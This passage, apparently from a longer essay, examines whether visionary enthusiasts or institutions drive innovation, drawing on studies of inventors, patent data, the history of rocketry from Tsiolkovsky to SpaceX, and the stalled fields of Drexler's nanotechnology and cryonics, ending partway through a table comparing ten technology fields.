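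This is better evidence for the visionary theory than anything in Hindsight. Chester Carlson, who invented xerography, made his first copy in 1938 in a rented room, and one company after another turned him down. He was committed to his machine before it had a market or an established field behind it. But the category of individual inventors also includes people in universities and similar institutions who were free to follow their own ideas, and many of them were doing ordinary academic research. Jewkes and his co-authors also chose the 61 cases themselves, so "more than half" may not hold for all major inventions.

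An individual inventor may not be indispensable either. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines independently in the 1930s. Individuals also seldom developed their inventions into products on their own. Carlson needed a research institute and a photographic company to turn his process into an office copier, which went on sale more than 20 years after his first copy. The study is mainly about who started an invention, and a firm may do most of the later work on something an outsider began.

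### How much minor changes contribute

Economists have measured that later work by its effect on costs. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander examined DuPont's rayon plants and divided the technical changes that made rayon cheaper into major and minor ones. At most of the plants, minor changes produced more than half the savings from new technology.

John Enos's study of oil refining found that most of the cost savings came from improving processes after they were introduced. These improvements lowered costs by about 4.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent from introducing new processes. Over ten years, improvement at that rate would reduce costs by 37 per cent, while the introduction of new processes would reduce them by 14 per cent.

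Catalytic cracking is in both Enos's study and the list of inventions by individuals. Jewkes and his co-authors credited it to Eugène Houdry, a French engineer who pursued the idea for years, while Enos measured what refiners gained from it and from later improvements. Both accounts can be right, because refiners needed a process before they could improve it. Cost studies show how the gains were spread over time, but not what would have happened to them if the original inventor had given up. That depends on whether a rival process would have appeared and been just as easy to improve.

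### Patents that the government paid for

*The Public Origins of American Innovation*, by the economist Paolo Surico and co-authors, measures inventions by their effect on the whole economy. American patents disclose whether the government was involved in the work, so the researchers could separate publicly funded inventions from private and joint ones since the Second World War. They then looked at how productivity, the economy's output from a given amount of labour and other inputs, changed after periods with unusually many government-backed patents.

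Productivity surged several years after such periods, according to London Business School's *Who really drives innovation?*, a 2026 summary of the research. Government-funded patents made up 2 per cent of patents but accounted for about 20 per cent of productivity growth. Even if private patents accounted for all of the remaining 80 per cent, the average government-funded patent would have contributed about 12 times as much as the average private one. This is strong evidence against weighting all inventions equally.

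The largest gains followed research funded by the National Institutes of Health and the NSF rather than by the Defense Department. This seems to favour TRACES over Hindsight, although Hindsight measured usefulness to weapons, and a better torpedo adds little to the economy's productivity. Surico and his co-authors also found that public research attracted private investment instead of displacing it. Young firms with public funding did better than established ones.

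These estimates rest partly on timing, so they are less certain than the results of a controlled experiment. A promising new field might attract government money and also raise productivity for other reasons. Patents are also an incomplete record of invention. Only 18 per cent of the Hindsight events involved a patent, so a study of patents would have missed most of the work that went into the weapons.

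Surico's results suggest that without public money many important inventions would have come later or not at all. We learn less from them about the people who received the money, because a government grant can pay for ordinary academic research or a visionary's long-term goal, and the patent looks the same either way. Some defence agencies have deliberately funded visionaries.

### The motives behind an event

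Hindsight came closest to examining why inventors did the work, but Isenson defined motivation narrowly, as whatever had led directly to each new idea. He deliberately excluded personal drives and whether people had sought out the work. On this definition, 48 per cent of the events began with a routine assignment and 11 per cent with a requirement in a contract. Fewer than 10 per cent began with a spontaneous idea within the group.

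The inventors also seemed conventional. They tended to stay with one employer and in the field they had studied, and Isenson described their surroundings as conservative and "almost routine". This is good evidence that most improvements to weapons did not require unconventional inventors. It is weaker evidence that visionary groups were unimportant, because an engineer who took a missile job hoping to reach the Moon would appear in the data as an employee on a routine assignment.

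The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reports that a smaller but significant number of important scientific contributions came from outside the recognised experts. The teams examined a sample of these and found that the successful scientist had typically disagreed with his colleagues about which approach was worth pursuing, left the group and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needed several independent sources of money. Scientists who committed to an unpopular approach sometimes succeeded, but we can't tell how often because the teams did not look for those who broke away and failed.

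The Defense Department had planned a second stage of the project, with behavioural studies of the inventors that would have covered their motivation, but it dropped those studies in favour of other research. By then the teams had collected the inventors' degrees, employers, military service and marital status, but not what they had hoped to build.

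## Did enthusiasts or armies create spaceflight?

The Defense Department never found out what its missile engineers had hoped to build, but the people who started modern rocketry wrote books, gave lectures and founded clubs to say that they wanted to travel to other planets. Bainbridge's claim about enthusiasts comes from his 1976 book *The Spaceflight Revolution*, which ranked this wish above any ordinary commercial, military or scientific motive. If he was right, a technology on which governments later spent hundreds of billions of dollars began with a few hundred hobbyists. Spaceflight is the strongest historical case for the importance of visionary groups.

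### Three theorists

In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a half-deaf schoolteacher in the Russian provinces, published the first mathematical argument that spaceflight was possible. It relies on what is now called the rocket equation. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a rocket that starts from rest reaches a speed of c × ln(M/m), where c is the speed of its exhaust, M is its mass with full tanks, m is its mass with empty tanks, and ln is the natural logarithm.

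A spacecraft in a low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. The exhaust of a black-powder rocket moves at about 1 kilometre a second, so to reach orbit the rocket would have to weigh about 2,400 times as much full as empty. With a liquid fuel and an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the ratio falls to between 13 and 14. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. Reaching space therefore required a better fuel than black powder, and the theorists settled on liquids. Armies had used simple powder rockets for centuries and had much less reason to change.

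The American physicist Robert Goddard published similar conclusions in 1919, and Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking Romanian, did so in 1923. This looks like a case of independent discovery, which suggests that the theory did not depend on any one of them. The goal of spaceflight was older than all three publications. *Cultivating the cosmos* (Brandau, 2012) shows that Germans were already discussing spaceflight in the late nineteenth century, and that cheap novels before the First World War presented the spaceship as the successor to the airship.

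Established institutions gave the theorists little help. Tsiolkovsky remained an outsider to professional and academic elites all his life, according to the historian Alexei Kojevnikov (2020), though he inspired many students and children. According to *Breaking the Chains of Gravity* (2015), Oberth's advisers rejected his doctoral thesis on rockets in 1922 because they thought spaceflight belonged in science fiction. Goddard had more support, including a university post and grants from the Smithsonian Institution, and in 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, but newspapers had already ridiculed him for saying that a rocket could work in space.

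### The rocket societies

In April 1924, students at an air force academy in Moscow formed what was probably the world's first group devoted to space travel. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2007) reconstructs its short history from Russian archives in *Making Spaceflight Modern*. The students advertised a public lecture for the end of May. Tickets sold out two days early, police had to control the crowd, and 179 people signed up for a new Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications. "Communications" was a common word for travel.

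The Society planned a laboratory, a journal and a competition to design a small rocket, but had no money for any of them. Audiences at its lectures most often asked how soon people would fly to the planets, and many members left when they learned that it might take decades. The Moscow city council refused to register the Society because too few of its members were scientists. The Society was closing down by December.

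Few of the Society's members later worked on rockets, and its practical influence on rocketry came mostly through one who did, the engineer Fridrikh Tsander. His former workmates at an aircraft factory had paid for his food while he designed a spaceship that would burn parts of its own body as fuel. In 1931 he founded a semi-amateur team, GIRD, which launched the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rockets in 1933. Tsander died that year, but his colleague Sergei Korolev later led the Soviet missile and space programmes. Siddiqi also credits the Society with changing the public's view of space travel from a mystical idea to an engineering problem.

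German enthusiasts founded their own society, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, in 1927, partly under the influence of Oberth's book. From 1930 its members tested small liquid-fuelled rockets at a site in Berlin, where an engineering student named Wernher von Braun joined them. Americans formed a society in 1930 and also built rockets. In 1941 four of its members started a company whose engine later powered the first aircraft to break the sound barrier. British law on explosives prevented the British Interplanetary Society, founded in 1933, from building rockets, so its members designed a Moon ship on paper.

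Enthusiasts in different countries read one another's work and exchanged letters. Siddiqi's *Competing Technologies, National(ist) Narratives, and Universal Claims* (2010) describes an informal network that stretched from the United States to the Soviet Union, and says that both the German missile programme of the 1930s and the smaller Soviet one benefited from it.

### The turn to the army

None of the societies could afford a large rocket. In April 1932 three officers from the German army's weapons department visited the Berlin site, and the department then arranged a research grant for von Braun, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. An interview published by the National WWII Museum links the army's interest in exotic weapons to the Treaty of Versailles, which had left the army small and restricted. With the army's money, von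 Braun's team moved to Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and built the V-2, which could carry a warhead 240 kilometres. Germany began firing V-2s at London and other cities in September 1944. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled the missiles, and thousands died.

Soviet enthusiasts went to the military too. In an interview with Fordham University about his book *The Red Rockets' Glare*, Siddiqi says that many amateur clubs asked the government for money to build rockets and, when the government refused, went back and offered to build rockets that could carry weapons. The Moscow students of 1924 had already listed military uses of the rocket among the topics they meant to study.

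Bainbridge calls this alliance a "military detour". In his account, von Braun and Korolev were shrewd entrepreneurs who used the German and Russian governments to advance the movement's goal. Some evidence from the time suggests that they still wanted to go into space. Stalin's police arrested Korolev in 1938, days after his work on a rocket-powered aircraft was suspended, and one source says they accused him of a "criminal lack of results". In 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, accused von Braun and his colleagues of diverting military money to space exploration. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, thinks there was some truth in such suspicions in both countries. Accusations by secret police are poor evidence, but these were made long before the first satellite, so they weren't influenced by hindsight.

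Later histories are less reliable on this point because the enthusiasts wrote many of them. In a chapter of Dick and Launius's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Siddiqi traces the popular story of a few noble visionaries to books by Willy Ley, a veteran of the German rocket clubs, and by von Braun himself. Von Braun put his own team at the centre of the story and gave too little credit to American groups, such as the rocket researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He also had an obvious reason to prefer a story about reaching the Moon to one about a weapon prisoners had built for Hitler.

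### From parallel behaviour to institutions

Bainbridge fits these events into a general scheme with four levels of social coordination:

- *Parallel behaviour*: individuals do roughly the same thing for similar reasons without directly influencing one another. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and the young Oberth are his examples.
- *Collective behaviour*: many people coordinate informally, as in a fad or a panic. In the 1920s, space enthusiasts found one another through publications.
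- *Social movement*: people who share a goal set up formal organisations, such as the rocket societies.
- *Societal institution*: an established body absorbs or takes over the movement, as government space programmes did.

On this view, a movement is most useful before any institution wants what it offers. Its members will work for years without pay or official approval. Once an institution takes over, it can provide far more money, but the early enthusiasm tends to get lost in bureaucracy, and the institution becomes very hard to change.

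The Soviet case does not fit this order well. Harrison writes that Soviet rocketry was "already militarised in the 1920s", when the armed forces had their own rocket laboratory. In 1933 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's chief of armament, had it merged with GIRD. The armed forces were therefore working on rockets at the same time as the enthusiasts, and some of the weapons they wanted, such as artillery rockets, had nothing to do with space.

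### The case for armies and states

Two historians who wrote after Bainbridge gave states a much larger role. In *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), Michael Neufeld explained the V-2 mainly by the German army's wish for a new long-range weapon. Walter McDougall's *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) emphasised technocracy, by which he meant a state funding and managing technological change for its own purposes. In his account, the Soviet Union was the first state to do this, and Sputnik pushed the United States to become more like it.

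The V-2's specifications support Neufeld. Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the programme, set them in 1936 against the Paris Gun, a giant cannon of the First World War. Harrison reports that the missile was to have twice the gun's range and ten times its payload, and to be small enough to travel on German railways. These requirements would have helped someone reach the Moon only because they called for a very large engine.

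The army had also become interested in rockets before it hired von Braun. Dornberger (1963) credits his superior Karl Becker, who in 1930 set the goals of developing a powder rocket for saturation bombardment and finding out what else rockets could do. Dornberger was not a neutral source, but the dates support him. However, the army became interested at the height of a public craze for rockets. In a radio talk based on Neufeld's earlier research into that craze, the engineer John Lienhard concludes that the V-2 was not "the fruit of military vision at all", and came instead from Oberth's science and popular fiction. Lienhard goes too far, since a craze could not have funded Peenemünde.

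The societies could have done little alone because a rocket like the V-2 cost too much. Harrison cites an estimate that the V-2 may have cost the German economy 50 percent more than the atomic bomb cost the much larger American economy. Even the army couldn't commit that much money by itself. Neufeld's article *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* opens in July 1943, when von Braun and Dornberger won Hitler over by showing him a film of a successful launch.

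Bainbridge replied in 2002 that these historians describe later phases of the story, and that the movement was "certainly" crucial at the very beginning. He allowed for debate about how long its influence lasted and when institutions took control. This concedes a good deal, because if the army was in charge from 1932, the German movement had led for less than ten years and had produced theory, publicity, some small rockets and a few trained people. He also doesn't address Becker's goals of 1930 or the Soviet military laboratory, both of which belong to the early phase. His remaining claim is that armies would not have taken up large liquid-fuelled rockets if enthusiasts had not shown them the way.

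### Would states have built long-range missiles anyway?

Harrison's analysis of rocket weapons helps to answer this, although he wasn't writing about Bainbridge. Small powder rockets were useful when soldiers fired many at once at nearby troops. At longer range, they scattered too widely to do much damage. Small liquid-fuelled rockets cost too much to fire at ordinary battlefield targets. Only a very large missile could hit something valuable enough to justify its price, such as a city. Armies therefore had little reason to buy anything between small powder rockets and very large missiles, and incremental improvement would probably have stopped at better artillery rockets.

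That is roughly what happened in the Soviet Union. Its engineers produced the Katyusha, a powder rocket fired in salvoes from trucks, which was the best rocket artillery of the war. Officials suspected those who wanted large liquid-fuelled rockets of being "space fanatics". Harrison thinks that with fewer obstacles the Soviet Union would have narrowed Germany's lead in rocket aircraft, but probably still wouldn't have moved to long-range missiles. He also rules out money as the main explanation, because Britain and the United States were richer per person than Germany and also lagged behind it in rocketry.

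All four countries had rocket societies, but only Germany built a large missile during the war, so societies were not enough. The German army's interest made the difference, along with von Braun's ability and a government willing to spend a fortune on a poor weapon. With only four countries to compare, we can't tell how much each of these causes mattered.

The V-2 was a poor weapon. It was inaccurate, often failed in flight and carried only a conventional warhead. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later said that supporting it was probably one of his most serious mistakes. A more careful army might well have refused to build it, and an enthusiast with good technical arguments helped persuade the German army to go ahead.

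After the war, other countries needed less imagination. When Soviet engineers examined pieces of a V-2 in 1944, they found that it was 15 to 20 times as powerful as their largest liquid-fuelled rocket. They immediately began thinking about building their own long-range missiles, before they knew anything about atomic weapons. Their ministries were slower. The head of the aircraft industry tried to recall his specialists from Germany, and the head of ammunition was busy with the atomic bomb. The leader of the rocket specialists ignored the recall order and looked for another patron, and Stalin gave rocketry to the armaments ministry in 1946.

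Without the societies, states would still have had other routes to liquid-fuelled rockets. The German engineer Hellmuth Walter, who started with submarine engines, built the motor for a rocket-powered fighter without any help from the space movement. Once atomic warheads became small enough to fit on missiles, in the 1950s, both superpowers would have had a strong reason to build such missiles. They would very probably have succeeded, but with no V-2 to copy and far fewer experienced engineers, it might have taken them about ten years longer, though nobody can calculate the delay with any confidence. Some enthusiasts would also have existed without the societies, including the amateurs who joined Caltech's rocket group in the 1930s.

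### Would missiles have led to spaceflight?

An intercontinental missile needs little modification to launch a satellite. It reaches about 7 kilometres a second, close to the 7.8 needed for a low orbit, so it can put a satellite into orbit with a light enough load or an extra stage. Armed forces also had their own reasons to want satellites, above all to photograph enemy territory.

The Soviet government was nevertheless in no hurry to launch a satellite. By the 1950s Korolev ran its intercontinental missile programme. Siddiqi told Fordham University that Korolev collected American newspaper articles about plans for a satellite and used them to persuade Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to let him have "a couple of rockets". Khrushchev was lukewarm even after Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957. The government saw how valuable the launch was only when the story filled Western front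 pages. Siddiqi concludes that Sputnik needed both the amateurs and the state.

Korolev probably had little effect on whether or when there would be a satellite. The United States had announced plans for its own satellite in 1955, and von Braun's team launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. If Korolev had worked only on weapons, the first satellite would have been American and launched slightly later.

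But which country launched the first satellite could have changed a great deal of what followed. McDougall wrote of the Soviet launch that no event since Pearl Harbor had "set off such repercussions in public life". The United States created its space agency, NASA, in 1958, put federal money into universities, and in 1961 committed to landing people on the Moon. If Americans had launched the first satellite, as they expected to, Congress would have had much less reason to pay for all this. Spy satellites and communications satellites would have come anyway, but people probably would not have landed on the Moon in 1969, and perhaps not at any time in the twentieth century.

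Weapons design also happened to help the Soviet programme. Harrison explains that Soviet engineers built very powerful rockets because their bombs were bulky, whereas the Americans worked more slowly to make their bombs smaller. The Soviet Union therefore had better rockets for lifting heavy spacecraft in the early years. No enthusiast had planned this advantage, but Korolev was in a position to use it.

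### The second movement

When the Moon landings ended in 1972, a new generation of enthusiasts started to organise in the United States. Michael Michaud (1986) studied them in *Reaching for the High Frontier*. By the mid-1980s, about 48 groups had between them over 300,000 members and budgets of more than $30 million a year. Some wanted better planetary science, others wanted private rockets, and the L-5 Society wanted O'Neill's space colonies.

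Later pro-space groups were far larger than the rocket societies of the 1930s but had much less effect on what governments did. Michaud found that they had played no significant role in most major space policy decisions since 1972. The exception was their part in defeating the Moon treaty, an agreement to limit private and national claims to the Moon's resources. Even then, they had powerful allies, who were mainly worried about similar rules for seabed mining, and blocking the treaty required no public spending.

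| What some of the groups wanted | What happened | Michaud's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A probe to Jupiter | Funded | Officials told him that the citizens' groups had not saved it |
| Satellites to beam solar power to Earth | No money, despite several bills in Congress | Lobbying failed |
| An American mission to Halley's comet | No money | Lobbying failed |
| A space station | President Reagan approved it in 1984 | NASA, the aerospace industry and Reagan's own convictions |

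Michaud had published articles on space colonisation, so he had no obvious motive to belittle the groups. He also thought they mattered in ways that don't appear in votes and budgets. In his view, they made ideas such as mining the Moon respectable by repeating them for years, trained organisers, many of whom moved on to jobs in government and industry, and connected people who later worked for new private rocket companies. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, and Michaud relied mostly on interviews with people in the field.

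In the 1930s enthusiasts had rare technical skills, and no one else was building large liquid-fuelled rockets. By the 1970s NASA and its contractors employed most of the experts, and enthusiast groups could only ask Congress to spend more. Michaud quotes an observer who called these groups "backstoppers, not initiators", since they mainly passed on ideas from professionals.

By 2002 Bainbridge thought the institutions had stalled. Nobody had gone beyond low Earth orbit for 30 years, and NASA had just cancelled the X-33, a test vehicle meant to lead to cheap launches. Between 1973 and 1998 the share of Americans who wanted more money for space had risen only from 7.8 to 10.8 per cent. Satellites already met the ordinary needs of business, science and defence, so he saw no conventional motive for going further. He proposed a new movement whose members would store their personalities in computers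 and one day live again on other worlds.

### SpaceX

Elon Musk founded SpaceX the same year. He had made a fortune from internet companies and wanted people to settle Mars. In 2001 he had joined the board of the Mars Society, one of the successors to the groups that Michaud studied. There was a market for launching satellites but not for taking settlers to Mars, so he was a visionary in the same sense as the rocket clubs. Unlike them, he could pay for his first rockets himself.

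Musk nearly ran out of money. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and the fourth succeeded in September 2008. NASA had been supporting the company since 2006, and in December 2008 gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Like von Braun and Korolev, Musk needed a government customer that wanted his rocket for a more ordinary purpose than his own.

Repeated engineering changes made launches cheaper. SpaceX crashed several boosters, the large lower stages of its rockets, while trying to land them. It first succeeded in December 2015 and first reused a booster on an orbital flight in 2017. Some boosters have since flown more than 30 times. In 2018 Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, put the cost of carrying a kilogram to low orbit at about $54,500 on the Space Shuttle and $2,720 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because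 the Shuttle also carried a crew and was expensive even for its time, and the Falcon figure assumes a full load. But the number of launches leaves little doubt that something important had changed. SpaceX launched Falcon rockets more than 130 times in 2024 and more than 160 times in 2025, whereas the Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

Most of the recent launches carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, which is the kind of paying business in space that Clarke looked for in 1945. SpaceX has not yet sent anyone to Mars.

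SpaceX is better evidence for the visionary theory than the V-2. In the 2000s the established launch companies had the engineers, customers and government contracts, and an experimental American rocket had landed upright in the 1990s, but none of them developed a reusable booster. In November 2025, Blue Origin became the second company to land an orbital rocket's booster. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, also wanted people to live in space, and as a student he had led his university's branch of a pro-space group. Without SpaceX, reusable boosters might therefore have arrived up to ten years later, or later still if Blue Origin learned from SpaceX's success.

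## Why did some ambitious fields become established and others stall?

SpaceX could fund itself with satellite launches while it worked towards Mars. Most visionaries have no such business, so whether their idea survives depends on whether it becomes a self-sustaining field, one that can attract money and people without relying on a particular small group or funder. Talented and energetic people have failed at this, including the two visioneers McCray followed most closely.

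### O'Neill and Drexler

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill asked a seminar of his best physics students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation. He decided it wasn't, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes so much energy, and he began designing settlements in open space. His physics was sound, but McCray writes that his cost estimate for the first settlement, slightly more than the Apollo programme had cost, relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections. The Space Shuttle then proved far more expensive to fly than NASA had predicted. Even a small trial settlement would have needed many launches, so O'Neill's supporters had no cheap way to show doubters that the idea worked.

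O'Neill did influence people who built other things. James Bennett, who had read him as a student, helped start a rocket company in California. The company's motor technology eventually went into SpaceShipOne, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004.

Eric Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant while an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1981 he published a paper about building with molecules. He argued that if chemists learned to design proteins, they could use them to make molecular devices. Those devices could make better machines, which could eventually produce materials to exact atomic specifications. His popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, centered on the assembler, a machine about the size of a protein that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. Drexler called this nanotechnology. He expected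 it to bring clean manufacturing and the repair of damaged cells, but warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

That year Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to promote and prepare for the technology. Many of its donors had made their money in software. Peterson thought they loved the idea that they could "do with atoms what you can do with bits". Drexler published his detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, six years after the popular book. He did no laboratory research, and McCray thinks that this and the publicity made him so controversial among scientists.

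### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never appear. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to work in the tiny space where a reaction happens, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them and stay attached.

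*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) printed four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule, not a single atom, and press it against the right spot on the product. The molecule's atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing would have to grip each one. In his example, a tool carries a reactive carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it into the product's surface. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, which do much of the chemistry in living cells, also work without fingers.

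Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it weakened the case for assemblers. Enzymes need water, he wrote, so an assembler based on them could not make a silicon crystal, steel, copper or most other materials that modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water would require a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that he was describing a factory, not a cell. In a cell or a test tube, molecules drift in liquid until the right ones meet. In a molecular factory, conveyors and positioning arms would bring them together. The machinery would keep each reactive molecule away from everything except its target, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He had calculated that, with suitable molecules, each step could be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

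Smalley answered that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, but usually not as intended. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and an arm that can only push, pull and twist doesn't control most of them. Controlling them would take a large group of other atoms arranged around the reaction, which is roughly what an enzyme is. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably by positioning alone.

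Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley overstated the need for water, since manufacturers make silicon and diamond without it. In 2004 Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist who would endorse the claim about water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley's objection about the short list was much stronger. Drexler could cite calculations for particular reactions, but nobody had built a machine that performed a long series of them.

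Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability p and nothing corrects the mistakes, a product that takes n steps has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being perfect. For a product that takes a million steps, that chance is 37 per cent with one error per million steps, but about 0.005 per cent with one error per 100,000. If each step added one atom, a million steps would build a diamond cube only about 18 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. Drexler's designs therefore relied on spare parts and fault tolerance as well as very low error rates.

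Some experiments have shown that chemistry by positioning is possible. According to the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), one team carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms. In 2004 Australian researchers trying to build a quantum computer put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The council described such work as slow and very difficult, and saw a "vast gulf" between it and large-scale manufacturing. Biochemists have also learned to design proteins, the first stage in Drexler's 1981 plan. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which grew out of ordinary research on how proteins fold.

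### The government funds a different nanotechnology

By the time of these letters, the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, very little of it on anything like an assembler. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, gives much of the credit for the programme to Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation who wanted to rid the subject of exaggerated claims. Roco helped organise a workshop on foreign research in 1997, then led a group of officials from several agencies, and in March 1999 presented a plan costing about $500 million to two White House advisers. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. That autumn Congress approved about $465 million, 72 per cent more than the government had spent on the field the year before.

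The initiative covered almost any research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, including new materials, electronics and medical sensors. Its supporters mostly used the standard arguments for funding science. They said that Japan and Europe were ahead, industry would not pay for such early work, and students would be drawn to it. Smalley told Congress that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", meaning grants would go to individual researchers across the country rather than to one or two giant laboratories.

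The organisers largely ignored Drexler, but some of them had learned from him. In 1998 Neal Lane, a physicist and senior government science official, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event" for his own work in the field. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, arguing that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

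McCray doubts that Drexler was indispensable. He thinks thousands of researchers would still be doing this work without Drexler, though perhaps under another name or in a more fragmented way. That seems right, because the scanning tunnelling microscope came from an IBM laboratory in Zurich and the arguments about Japan did not depend on assemblers. Drexler may have interested politicians and a few scientists earlier, so that some of the money came sooner. Almost none of it went to the programme he wanted, a coordinated engineering effort to build molecular factories.

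Drexler's supporters then tried to get an official study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The Foresight Institute told Nanotechnology Now that a bill before Congress had included such a study, but that a last-minute change had replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine positioning them, as water does when it freezes. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for a nanotechnology trade group, as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

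In the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the US Congress ordered a second study, on responsible development, and listed self-replicating machines among the study's topics. Congress therefore asked for advice on how to control such machines but not on whether anyone could build them.

The National Research Council's committee dealt quickly with self-assembly, because manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple sensors. The committee also chose to examine molecular manufacturing, and wrote that its feasibility would depend on how fast, accurate and efficient the machines could be. It noted that supporters had offered technical arguments on all three. The Foresight Institute welcomed the committee's call for small experiments to test the principles, though such experiments would have been just as useful in 1986.

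### Quarrels with neighbouring scientists

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. It has stalled for even longer than molecular manufacturing. In January 1967 the preservation of James Bedford, a retired psychology professor in California, was front-page news, but fifty years later companies had preserved only about 250 people. Cryonicists were among Drexler's first supporters, because molecular machines might be able to repair frozen tissue. Their support did not help his reputation with academic scientists.

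Luke Muehlhauser studied what helps or harms a young field in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was considering how to build up research on the risks of AI. The usual methods of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, had often worked in other fields, such as bioethics. Muehlhauser also compared cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which had grown unusually slowly, and noticed that their advocates had made similar mistakes.

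In both fields, advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. This annoyed scientists in the nearest established field, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. They saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own results, and some wrongly suspected that the ideas were also well funded. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, who were the people best qualified to help. The scientists responded by keeping the advocates out.

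Cryobiologists seem to have gone furthest. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the rules of their professional societies to exclude cryonicists, and threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels. They also asked California's funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. But Muehlhauser took these details from a history by a cryonicist, who had a motive to make the scientists look bad.

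Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this had made a difference. He allowed that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why both fields grew slowly. If it is impossible to revive a frozen person or build an assembler, the advocates might have gained more support by being more polite, but they still would not have succeeded. Even if both are possible, a careful scientist in 1990 could reasonably have decided that they were too far off to spend a career on.

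Publicity alone can't have made a field stall. The rocket enthusiasts of the 1920s sold out lecture halls before they had launched anything, and some of them later ran national missile programmes. Unlike Drexler and the cryonicists, they could build a small, cheap version and clearly see whether it worked, so the Berlin club had something to show the German army.

### Ten fields compared

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to replace such stories with a more systematic comparison, in a project connected with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They chose ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a particular technology, and judged that eight had become self-sustaining. The other two were atomically precise manufacturing, which is another name for Drexler's programme, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a plan to reverse ageing by repairing the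 damage it causes.

For each field, Snodin and Kinniment listed 29 factors that might help it grow, such as whether an early prototype existed, and recorded a yes or no for each factor in every year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. They also picked the year in which someone first deliberately worked on the technology and the year in which the field became self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* explains their choices, which they describe as speculative.

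| Field | Established | Event that decided the date | Main causes, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several governments admitted to secret programmes | Success of nuclear fission; a false report that started a race |
| AI | 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College brought researchers together | Computers; brain research; military interest |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries | Progress on ordinary lithium batteries |
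| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government asked for research proposals | A 1994 method for breaking codes with a quantum computer |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers appeared in one issue of *Nature* | Better laboratory methods; government money |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were active and the US initiative had begun | One persistent scientist |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Two scientists found a way to prevent severe inflammation | The same two scientists |
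| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | A public tasting of a prototype burger | A few believers; progress in growing tissue |

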